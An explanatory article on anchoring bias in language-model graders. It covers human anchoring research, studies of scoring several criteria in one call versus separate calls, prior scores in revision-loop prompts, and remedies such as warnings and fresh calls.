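# Anchoring Bias in Language Model Graders and Ways to Reduce It

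## Language model graders and the anchoring effect

A language model grader, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model prompted to judge a piece of work. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even when it has no bearing on the question. An earlier score is often part of the text a grader receives or has just written. If that score moves the later one, two scores that agree may hold little more information than the first alone.

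### What graders do

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the basic forms of the task. In single-answer grading, the model reads one answer and scores it. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, while absolute scores are likely to change if a different model does the grading. Either form can also include a reference solution, which helps most in mathematics. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution.

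Scores are normally based on a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, used a scale from 0 to 5 on which anything below 1 is unacceptable, 3 up to 4 is good and only a 5 is excellent. The pass mark is 4.0. They also had a model label messages from a company's compliance system as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A label can't shift slightly the way a score can, so a pull towards an earlier label is visible only if it changes the verdict.

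Graders are attractive because human ratings are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Developers now use graders for much more than ranking chatbots. Kapetanovic and colleagues list preference learning (training a model towards the answers that a grader rates higher), content moderation, arbitration between automated agents, and revision loops that repeat until a grader accepts the draft.

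In a revision loop, a grader can see the score it gave an earlier draft. For example, a draft that scores 3.2 goes back to the model that wrote it, and the revision reaches the grader with a note saying that this is the second attempt and the previous score was 3.2. If the pass mark is 4.0, anchoring that lowers the new score by a few tenths could keep a good revision in the loop. People who build such systems tend to assume independence, meaning that a judgement is the same whether or not earlier judgements are visible.

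### How an earlier score reaches the next one

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a digit. The model computes a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far, which includes the instructions, the rubric, the work under review, any notes attached to it, and the reply up to that point. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Training can teach a model to give some of the text very little weight, but nothing in the procedure prevents an earlier score from influencing the next one.

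Chance also plays a part. Suppose a grader has a 60% probability of giving an essay a 4 for clarity and a 40% probability of giving it a 3, and it gives the 3. The model then scores accuracy with that 3 in its context. A fresh call, meaning a new request that contains nothing from earlier judgements, might well have produced a 4 for clarity. Order matters too, because a model asked for its score before its reasons writes the reasons with the score already in its context.

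Kapetanovic and colleagues observed this kind of shift in a single digit. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model well behind the strongest of 2026, to score a piece of creative writing, and recorded its probabilities for the score digit. With no history in the prompt, the model put 93% on 5 and 7% on 4. When they added a short block with a revision notice, an attempt number and a prior score below the pass mark, nearly all the probability moved to 4, even though the writing was the same. They had chosen this example because the effect was strong there. The block also contained more than a score, so the experiment cannot show that the score alone caused the shift.

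### The wheel of fortune

The standard demonstration in people comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked participants to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant first judged whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65.

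Payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Telling people to ignore the number does not reliably remove it either. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* cites work in which people still moved towards an anchor that the experimenters had told them to disregard. The wheel result is hard to explain as a sensible use of evidence, because the number gave no information about the United Nations. An earlier score in a grader's prompt at least looks like a judgement of the same work, so it may sometimes make sense to heed it.

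To compare one experiment with another, researchers divide the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. This is the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, that gives (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that estimates moved as much as the anchor did. On a rubric, a grader that gives a piece of work 3.8 after seeing an earlier score of 4, and 3.2 after seeing an earlier score of 2, has an index of (3.8 − 3.2) ÷ (4 − 2) = 0.6 ÷ 2, or 0.3.

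The measure comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They also had a calibration group give estimates without an anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Such a group is needed alongside the index because the index compares two groups who both saw an anchor, so it doesn't show how much each anchor shifted the estimates. If participants would have answered 25% without the wheel, then only the 65 shifted their answers, but the index would still be 0.36. Likewise, the anchoring effect in a grader is the shift from the judgement that the same grader gives when it sees no earlier score.

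Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, computed the index for language models, though they tested estimation rather than grading. They wrote 60 questions, such as how many fjords there are in Norway. The model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor and then gave a figure, with 100 runs for the high anchor and 100 for the low one. The index was 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and 0.62 for the very small Llama-3.2-1B. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

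The stronger models of that period still anchored, though somewhat less than people do. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index on each question, which pushes the figures up a little because moving away from the anchor counts the same as moving towards it. All the models they tested are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

### Two explanations of anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. According to Simmons and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, a person checks whether the current value is good enough, moves further from the anchor if it is not, and repeats this until satisfied. Most people find a wide range of values plausible, so they stop near the end of the range closest to the anchor. Someone who thinks that anything from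 20% to 50% could be right will stop near 20% when starting from 10%, and near 50% when starting from 65%.

This account predicts that people who try harder will adjust further, but payoffs made no difference in the wheel experiment. Simmons and colleagues reply that people are often unsure which way to adjust, and that this uncertainty can keep the experimenter from detecting the adjustment.

The other main explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is about memory. Grau and Bohner (2014), in *Anchoring Revisited*, illustrate it with the question of whether Germany's mean annual temperature is higher or lower than 20°C. To answer, a person tests the idea that it is 20°C and recalls facts that fit, such as hot summers. Those facts are still in mind when the person is then asked for an estimate. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines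 the anchoring effect*, inferred that the effect should disappear when the estimation question would have brought the same facts to mind anyway, because the comparison with the anchor then adds nothing.

Neither explanation is secure. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the findings the memory account rests on. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* challenges the adjustment account, reporting no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) offers another explanation, based on experiments suggesting that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. The same paper describes anchoring as one of the best-established effects in psychology, but one whose causes are not fully understood.

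Grau and Bohner raised the possibility that people instead recall information that fits their own answer to the "higher or lower" question, rather than the anchor. They asked 106 volunteers 25 general-knowledge questions. The anchoring effect was large when participants placed the true value above the high anchor or below the low one, and absent on average when they placed it on the expected side. It would be a mistake to rely heavily on this split.

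People who say that the true value lies above the high anchor may have believed it was high from the start, and would then have given a high estimate without an anchor. Their other finding, that more people said the true value lay beyond the anchor than an unanchored pilot group's estimates implied (27% against an expected 16% for the more distant anchors), is less open to that objection. It suggests that the anchor may already influence people when they compare the true value with it, before they give an estimate.

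The two accounts suggest different ways to correct a grader. If anchoring comes from stopping adjustment too soon, longer reasoning should help. If it comes from one-sided recall, the grader needs facts that count against the anchor, which is the idea behind the "consider the opposite" exercises that psychologists have tried on people. But both accounts are theories of human minds, and we don't know whether anything inside a language model resembles adjustment or recall. A remedy based on either theory therefore needs to be tested on graders.

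### Where a grader's anchor comes from

Sometimes the anchor is a score that the grader gave earlier in the same reply. If a prompt asks for marks on clarity, accuracy and style together, the model's first two scores are already in its context when it grades style. People can similarly anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence start with 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 among those who saw it start with 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman's interpretation was that the students anchored on the result of their own first few multiplications.

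A grader's context can also contain its own verdict from an earlier turn, typically because a user has asked it to check its work. The old score then answers the same question as the new one, and the conversation history identifies it as the model's own. The score can also come from a human reviewer, another grader, or a classifier earlier in the pipeline whose label is passed along with the item.

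The model receives all of these anchors as text, but they need different fixes. A developer can split a long scoring request into separate ones, start a fresh call instead of continuing the conversation, or delete the outside score from the prompt. Outside scores are easier to study because a researcher can pick them at random, so any tendency to follow them is anchoring. A model's own earlier score is harder to study because it comes from the same model reading the same work, so the second score would usually be close to the first even if the model could not see it. Before treating agreement between the two as evidence of anchoring, a researcher needs to compare it with the agreement between fresh calls.

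Psychologists have argued over a similar distinction in people. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, participants who described their thinking mentioned adjustment when they had come up with the anchor themselves but not when the experimenter had provided it. Simmons and colleagues later argued that the distinction is not fundamental.

Position bias is a separate fault in which a grader favours an answer because of its place in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Unlike position bias, anchoring requires an earlier score or verdict, and swapping the answers does not remove the anchor.

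## Scoring several qualities in one reply

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) is an early account of anchoring among the scores a grader writes in a single reply. Its headline number is weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears, and comparisons on newer models suggest that part of the reported effect has another cause.

### GPT-4's nearly identical scores

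Stureborg and colleagues used SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Human experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities: coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content). The grader, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, gave all four scores in one reply, in that order, on a scale from 1 to 10.

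GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, where 1 would mean that either score could be calculated exactly from the other. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.315. Squaring these correlations shows that one score accounts for about 96% of the variation in the other for GPT-4, and about 10% for the experts. A summary can read smoothly and still get the facts wrong, so a grader that judged the two qualities separately should not have produced scores this strongly correlated.

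However, the experts' correlation of 0.315 may understate how closely the two qualities go together in these summaries. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, while GPT-4 often gave low scores. When one set of scores hardly varies, small disagreements make up much of its variation, and the correlation tends to be low. This effect seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A more serious problem is that scores can correlate highly without anchoring. Psychologists have long known that human raters let an overall impression influence every separate score, which they call the halo effect. If GPT-4 had judged a summary poor overall before writing any number, it would have scored both coherence and consistency low. The two scores would have matched even if the first had been hidden from the model when it wrote the second.

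One way to separate the two explanations is to put a randomly chosen coherence score into the reply and check whether the consistency score follows it. Kapetanovic and colleagues randomised the earlier score in their work on revision rounds, but Stureborg and colleagues let GPT-4 choose its own, and accepted that some of the correlation was legitimate. The 0.979 shows that the scores were not independent, but it does not show why.

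### Changing the order

Their second experiment is better evidence because they deliberately varied the position of one quality, coherence. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker OpenAI model, scored all four qualities in one reply, with coherence first, second, third or fourth. For each position, they measured how well the coherence scores agreed with the experts' scores.

Kendall's tau measured how closely the grader's ranking of the summaries matched the experts' ranking. It is the number of pairs of summaries that the grader and the experts put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. Tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 when it came third and 0.368 when it came fourth.

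A halo formed on first reading should affect coherence about equally wherever coherence comes in the list, so a decline with position is easier to explain if the earlier scores had some influence. But the decline is small. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.400 means that the grader and the experts agreed on the order of 70% of pairs, and 0.359 means 68%. Tau was also slightly higher in the fourth position than in the third, and Stureborg and colleagues gave no margin of error for the four figures. When they changed GPT-4's scale from 1–5 to 1–10, its tau on coherence changed more, rising from 0.332 to 0.450.

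Two papers from 2026 applied the same idea to other models and checked whether the scores themselves changed. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used SummEval and HANNA, a collection of short stories with six criteria. It rotated the order of the criteria in a balanced way and tested each combination of grader and criterion separately. In 58 of 60 combinations, the score depended on the criterion's position. This is much firmer evidence that order matters than four values of tau. With so many texts, however, even a small shift will be statistically significant if it is consistent enough.

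*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports a similar test on nine criteria for judging business ventures. Reordering the criteria produced statistically significant shifts in the scores for all nine with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, five with GPT-5 and four with GPT-5-mini. The newer models seem less sensitive to order, but are still affected by it. The paper recommends randomising the order of the criteria between runs, which spreads out the effect but does not remove it.

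None of these experiments can show exactly what causes an order effect. Moving a criterion down the list puts more scores before it, but also moves its description to a different place in the prompt. Either change could shift its score.

### What remains in separate calls

Scoring each quality in a fresh call can help distinguish anchoring on an earlier score from a halo effect. This kind of anchoring must disappear because the grader has no earlier score to follow, but a halo effect can remain because the grader still reads the whole text each time.

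Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, found that qualities influence each other a good deal even when a model scores them in separate calls. In one of their examples, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is reasoning about a summary's relevance but marks it down for being disjointed and lacking narrative flow, which is a complaint about coherence.

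Li and Chaturvedi used a statistic called CorrGap to measure how much a grader's score for one quality is affected by other qualities. Suppose human raters score one summary high for relevance and low for everything else, and score another high for everything. A grader that lets other qualities affect its relevance score will score the first summary less accurately. So for each quality, Li and Chaturvedi split the texts into a half whose human scores were even across qualities and a half whose scores were uneven, keeping the human scores for that quality similar in both. They then calculated the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores in each half. CorrGap is the difference between the two correlations, and it should be close to zero for a grader that judges each quality on its own.

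They tested ten models that reasoned in writing before scoring one quality per call. On SummEval, CorrGap averaged between 0.20 and 0.30 depending on the model. It was statistically significant for all four qualities in nine of the models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and for three of the four in the tenth. Human annotators agreed with each other about equally well on both halves, which suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because uneven texts are harder to score. The gap looks like halo, and an earlier score cannot have caused it because no call contained a score for another quality.

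Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared joint and separate scoring on Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has five criteria. To measure halo, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the grader and the difficulty of the criterion. Sunkavalli then calculated how strongly the differences between actual and predicted scores were correlated across criteria, and took the average correlation as the amount of halo. These differences are correlated if a grader that is unexpectedly generous to an essay on one criterion tends to be generous to it on the others too.

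Six cheaper models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, scored 125 essays on one criterion per call instead of all five in one call. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six models. Sunkavalli added this test after the preregistered part of the study and labelled it exploratory.

The 0.16 that remained can't be due to earlier scores, because the grader saw none. The part that went away may have been anchoring, but a separate call also removes the descriptions of the other four criteria, and a grader that has just read all five may be more inclined to judge the essay as a whole. These models had no room to reason before scoring either, because Sunkavalli capped each reply at 100 tokens. The result is consistent with a mixture of anchoring and halo, but these two numbers aren't enough to determine the proportions.

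Sunkavalli also compared graders with trained human raters on two sets of English essays and did not find the contrast that Stureborg and colleagues had reported between GPT-4 and experts. The graders' median halo was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, while the human raters' halo was between 0.36 and 0.59. These values depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted, and Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved. Still, it suggests that correlated scores alone are poor evidence of a fault specific to language models.

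### One quality per call

Stureborg and colleagues recommended that graders score only one quality per call. They combined this with three other recommendations in a new grader, which did better than an earlier method on part of a second set of summaries. However, that set has only one human score per summary, so the test could not show whether separating the qualities helps. In another comparison, GPT-4's joint and separate scores for the same summaries agreed at 0.513 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Repeated runs of one prompt agreed at 0.587, so much of the disagreement between joint and separate scores may have been ordinary variation between runs.

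Li and Chaturvedi tested the recommendation more directly on three open models, averaging results over news summaries, conversations, stories and review summaries. Kendall's tau again measures agreement with human scores. A lower CorrGap is better.

| Model | Tau, separate | Tau, joint | CorrGap, separate | CorrGap, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.415 | 0.414 | 0.183 | 0.189 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.161 | 0.152 |
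| Qwen3 32B | 0.407 | 0.409 | 0.164 | 0.205 |

On average, joint scoring made almost no difference to agreement with people. The one larger change was on SummEval, where Llama's tau was 0.461 with separate calls and 0.414 with a joint call. Joint scoring clearly increased the influence of other qualities only in Qwen3, and slightly reduced it in Gemma.

Telling the grader that other qualities should not affect its score changed the average CorrGap by at most 0.003. Li and Chaturvedi had more success using a model to delete remarks about other qualities from the grader's written reasoning, then having the grader score again from what was left. This lowered CorrGap by about 0.02 in each model and left agreement with people roughly unchanged. Most of the gap remained, so the off-topic remarks probably account for only a small part of how one quality affects the score for another.

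Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report the largest of these comparisons, which also uses the newest models, in an appendix to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. In September 2026 they ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' faster, cheaper ranges, on 1,021 pieces of work with human judgements. The work fell into nine groups, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by language learners. Each model judged every item twice, once with the whole rubric in a single request and once with a separate request for each criterion.

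That gave 27 accuracy comparisons, one for each model and group. In 16 of them, the two methods were within 5 percentage points of each other with reasonable confidence, and 7 were inconclusive. Joint scoring was significantly better in 2 and worse in 2. After correction for the number of tests, only the two improvements remained significant on the main test, although a second test also supported one of the declines.

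Both improvements were on the learners' essays, where joint scoring raised accuracy by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the advice to score one quality per call, but the graders may not have become much better at judging each quality. They were much too harsh on these essays. Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human scores with separate requests and 1.05 below with joint ones, so some of the gain may come from milder scoring. On cohesion, one of the six criteria, Luna's accuracy fell from 44.6% to 32.6% with joint scoring.

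The two methods were similarly accurate on average but did not always give the same scores. Switching methods changed Luna's verdict on 24.3% of individual criteria, DeepSeek's on 22.6% and Gemini's on 11.6%. Some of this is repeat noise, the variation between scores when the same grader scores the same item again in a fresh call. To measure it, Rao and Callison-Burch sent a tenth of the joint requests a second time. On those items, changing the method altered more verdicts than repeating the request did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 10.3 for DeepSeek and 3.5 for Gemini. They ran the two methods eight days apart, so changes in the models could have contributed. Even so, a teacher checking whether a particular student is weak on grammar or on argument can expect the choice of method to matter sometimes.

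Equal accuracy also does not rule out anchoring, since an earlier score can pull a later one towards the human rating as easily as away from it. Unlike GPT-4, the models reason before they answer, so they can consider the whole rubric before writing any verdict. The standard prompt of Stureborg and colleagues asked for the score first and the reasons afterwards. This difference could explain why joint scoring did so little harm, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not test that.

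The usual argument against separate calls is that they cost more, but the cost grows much more slowly than the number of calls. Scoring the 1,600 SummEval summaries on four qualities takes 1,600 joint calls or 6,400 separate ones, and Stureborg and colleagues thought separate calls infeasible for some tasks with long documents and very many labels. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests for separate scoring, but paid 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost is for the text the model writes, and it writes a verdict and an explanation for each criterion either way. Some providers also charge less for instructions repeated at the start of every request. On the dialogues with ten criteria, separate scoring with Gemini took ten times as many requests and cost about two and a half times as much.

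## An earlier score left in the grader's prompt

When a grader scores several qualities in one reply, the anchors are scores it generated itself. Kapetanovic and colleagues instead picked the earlier score at random and wrote it into the prompt, so if scores fall when that score is included, something in the prompt caused the drop.

### Three versions of the same prompt

The experiment used 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2, which was not a grader, wrote one answer to each task under instructions to make it competent but not exceptional. The researchers replaced any answers that were uniformly excellent or poor. Every grader then read the same 20 answers in every condition.

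In the first condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In the second, it also stated that the answer was a revision. In the third, it also contained a block with the revision notice, an attempt number from 1 to 4, and a prior score picked at random between 0 and 3.99. Every prior score was below the pass mark of 4.0, as in a real revision loop, where only failing answers are revised and graded again.

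Eight models graded each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses tokens). Of the 192,000 attempts, 185,271 produced a usable score, and small open models accounted for most of the failures. All eight models are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

The 100 repeats give a precise average for each text, but there are only 20 texts, and the repeats don't measure how much the effect would differ on others. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore calculated one effect per text for each model, then repeatedly drew random sets from the 20 texts, allowing the same text to appear more than once. The 95% intervals below show how much a model's average effect varied between these sets.

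### How far the scores fell

The table compares grading with the full metadata block to grading with no metadata. Acceptance is the share of scores of 4.0 or higher, and changes in it are given in percentage points.

| Model | Change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
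| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them barely. Claude's interval is wide because the effect differed a lot between texts. The two increases in acceptance at the bottom of the table are within the margin of error.

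A large fall in score does not always mean a large fall in acceptance, because the number of acceptances lost depends on how many scores were just above 4.0 to begin with. Llama 3.2 3B's scores fell more than three times as much as Gemma's, but it lost fewer acceptances. For Claude, the block changed about 22% of all verdicts from pass to fail on unchanged texts.

The effect was weakest in code review, where the average across models was −0.047. In the other three categories it was between −0.28 and −0.34. The effect did not steadily increase or decrease with model size, since the smallest Llama anchored most and the middle one least.

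Lack of room to rise can't fully explain why the scores fell. If a grader gives a text nearly 5 without the block, almost any disturbance will lower the score. But Kapetanovic and colleagues also found a drop in the 60 combinations of model and text whose average score without the block was between 3.0 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average drop over all 60 was 0.227.

It is less clear which part of the block caused the effect, since a grader might mark down a text just for being on its fourth attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would require a matched prompt containing an irrelevant number.

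Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used a related control in estimation questions. They put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before each question, and in the control version they replaced its number with a string of Xs of the same token length. Any difference between the two versions must then come from the number. Another option is to measure how much each part of a prompt contributes to the answer's probability, as *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does for the anchor in numerical questions.

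The revision notice may account for some of the drop. On the earlier creative-writing example, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.36 with the full block. So the notice alone produced about a third of the drop on that text.

However, telling a grader that a text is a revision does not always lower the score. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six graders score revised answers with and without the revision history. With the history, scores rose by 1% to 2% for GPT-4-Turbo, GLM-4, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2, and fell by 5.5% for ChatGPT and 3.2% for GPT-4o. The history included the original answer but no failing score, which may be why the direction varied.

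The experiment also used only low anchors. The researchers had chosen texts that would typically score between 3 and 5, so most prior scores were well below what the texts would otherwise have received. A grader that moves towards the prior score will give lower scores, but so will a grader that is stricter with texts that have failed before. A high prior score on a mediocre text would distinguish the two, because only the first grader would give the text a higher score.

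### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

If a grader moves its score towards the prior score, it should score a text lower after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on the creative-writing example with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. Nearly all the probability moved from 5 to 4 whichever prior score the block contained. The probability of a 4 changed by 0.0002 for each extra point of prior score. They describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the block matters but the size of the score hardly does.

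The probability of the first digit does not show whether the prior score affected the digits after the decimal point. GPT-4.1 must have been writing scores with decimals, because the average score with the block was 4.36 even though the first digit was practically always a 4.

Llama 3.2 3B showed a weak version of the same pattern, with a fall of 0.12 and little sensitivity to the number. The two larger Llama models barely reacted to the block on this test, so their response also varied little with the number.

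Kapetanovic and colleagues got a different result on a summary about relativity, where each extra point of prior score raised GPT-4.1's full score by an average of 0.267 points. The average score was 4.245 without the metadata block and 3.817 with it. Assuming a linear relationship, the score would be about 3.42 after a prior score of 1.0, which is 0.8 lower than without metadata, and about 4.20 after a nearly passing 3.9, which is almost unchanged.

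On the summary, GPT-4.1's scores did move towards the number. This is much closer to what psychologists call anchoring, and the slope is not far below the anchoring index of 0.34 that Huang and colleagues found for GPT-4o on estimation questions. But each of the two tests used only one text, so neither pattern is necessarily typical of GPT-4.1, let alone of graders in general.

### Earlier labels

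Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested labels, using 441 messages from the compliance system. Each message had a human label and one from an older model, Llama 3 8B, which was right on only 219. GPT-4.1 then labelled the messages again.

The first test used the 222 messages that the older model had mislabeled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.62% of these labels with no metadata, 22.97% with the revision notice alone, and 11.26% with a block containing the original wrong label. A second model meant to catch the first one's mistakes therefore caught roughly half as many when it saw the first label. The revision notice can't explain this drop, because it didn't lower the correction rate on its own.

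These messages were hard even without an anchor. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as the older model 65.77% of the time when that label was not in the prompt, and 81.53% of the time when it was. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the anchor.

The second test used the 219 messages that the older model had labelled correctly. The researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random for each message and showed GPT-4.1 that label as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.26% to 68.49%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had labelled correctly without the anchor, it gave 17 the assigned wrong label when the anchor was present.

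Kapetanovic and colleagues report no repeat run without an anchor, so a few of those 17 might have changed anyway. But random changes should not favour the assigned label, and overall agreement with it rose from 11.42% to 18.72%. Besides blocking corrections, the earlier labels therefore caused GPT-4.1 to make errors it would not otherwise have made.

### Warnings and chain of thought

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two obvious remedies with GPT-4.1 on the relativity summary. The first was a warning to judge only by the rubric and disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notices. The second was a chain-of-thought instruction to assess each criterion separately, with evidence from the text, before giving a score.

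| Instruction | No metadata | Full block | Shift | Slope on prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Chain of thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Chain of thought increased the shift by almost half, a difference well outside the margin of error. The warning left the shift about the same. Chain of thought also increased the total number of tokens by 17.7%, and the warning increased it by 6.2%.

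The warning brought the slope down to almost zero, but every prior score lowered the result by nearly half a point. With the warning, GPT-4.1's fitted score for the summary was about 4.05 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.03 after a 3.9, compared with 4.50 when there was no block. The slope doesn't measure a shift that is the same for every anchor, so a researcher who compared only the first two conditions would conclude that the model was now ignoring the earlier score. Jacowitz and Kahneman needed a group without an anchor for the same reason.

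The no-metadata condition also has to use the same instructions, because the warning raised GPT-4.1's score by about a quarter of a point even when there was no metadata to ignore. Someone who compared only the two full-block scores, 3.817 and 4.043, might wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half the effect.

It is not clear why chain of thought made things worse. The model may have used the prior score in its reasoning, but the published results do not include an analysis of that reasoning. The replies were only about 50 tokens longer than usual, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason at length, still lowered its scores by 0.269 in the main experiment.

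Results are similarly mixed for estimation questions. Huang and colleagues found that asking for careful thought slightly increased the share of anchored questions in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A more elaborate prompt told the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, then answer again. This reduced the share from 34.7% to 24.7% in Llama but left it at about 40% in Qwen. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) told models from the outset that the hints in the prompt "may or may not be relevant". They still found anchoring, and neither chain of thought nor an instruction to ignore the hints fully removed it.

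The warning worked better on the compliance labels. Among the messages that the older model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the warning was 74.43% both with and without the wrong label. The estimated loss was therefore zero, though the margin of error allows a loss of about five percentage points. Seven of the 163 correct verdicts changed to the assigned wrong label, but improvements on other messages offset them. With chain of thought, accuracy fell from 68.04% to 62.56%, and the experiment could not distinguish this loss from the loss with the ordinary prompt.

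The warning only partly solved the problem on messages that the older model had got wrong. When given the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 29.73% of these messages without the label and 22.52% with it. The latter is still twice the share it corrected with the ordinary prompt and the label.

Telling a grader to ignore an earlier score is different from hiding the score from it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) takes this distinction from research on discrimination and sycophancy. A developer can hide the score by making a fresh call that contains only the task, the current draft and the rubric, while the software that runs the loop keeps the attempt number and the old score in its own records. This removes the anchor for any model, whereas an instruction to ignore the score needs testing on each new combination of model and task.

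Sometimes the grader needs part of the history, for example to check whether a revision fixed a particular fault. It then needs a description of the fault, but not the earlier score. The description could also make the grader harsher. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test this, but a developer might guard against it by asking for the check and the score in separate calls.

### When an earlier score is evidence

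A serious objection to calling any of this a bias is that the prompt did not reveal that the earlier score was random. The score looked like a low rating from another evaluation, which a sensible person would take into account. Kapetanovic and colleagues themselves cite research on human raters in which seeing earlier scores can improve calibration when individual ratings are noisy.

Basic statistics supports the objection. Suppose that a grader's own reading of a text has an error variance of A, and that an earlier score has an independent error variance of B. The combined estimate with the smallest expected error is a weighted average, in which the earlier score has this weight:

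weight on the earlier score = A ÷ (A + B)

If the earlier score and the grader's own reading are equally reliable, the earlier score should get half the weight. A weight of 0.267, the slope on the relativity summary, would be right if the earlier score's error variance were nearly three times that of the grader's reading.

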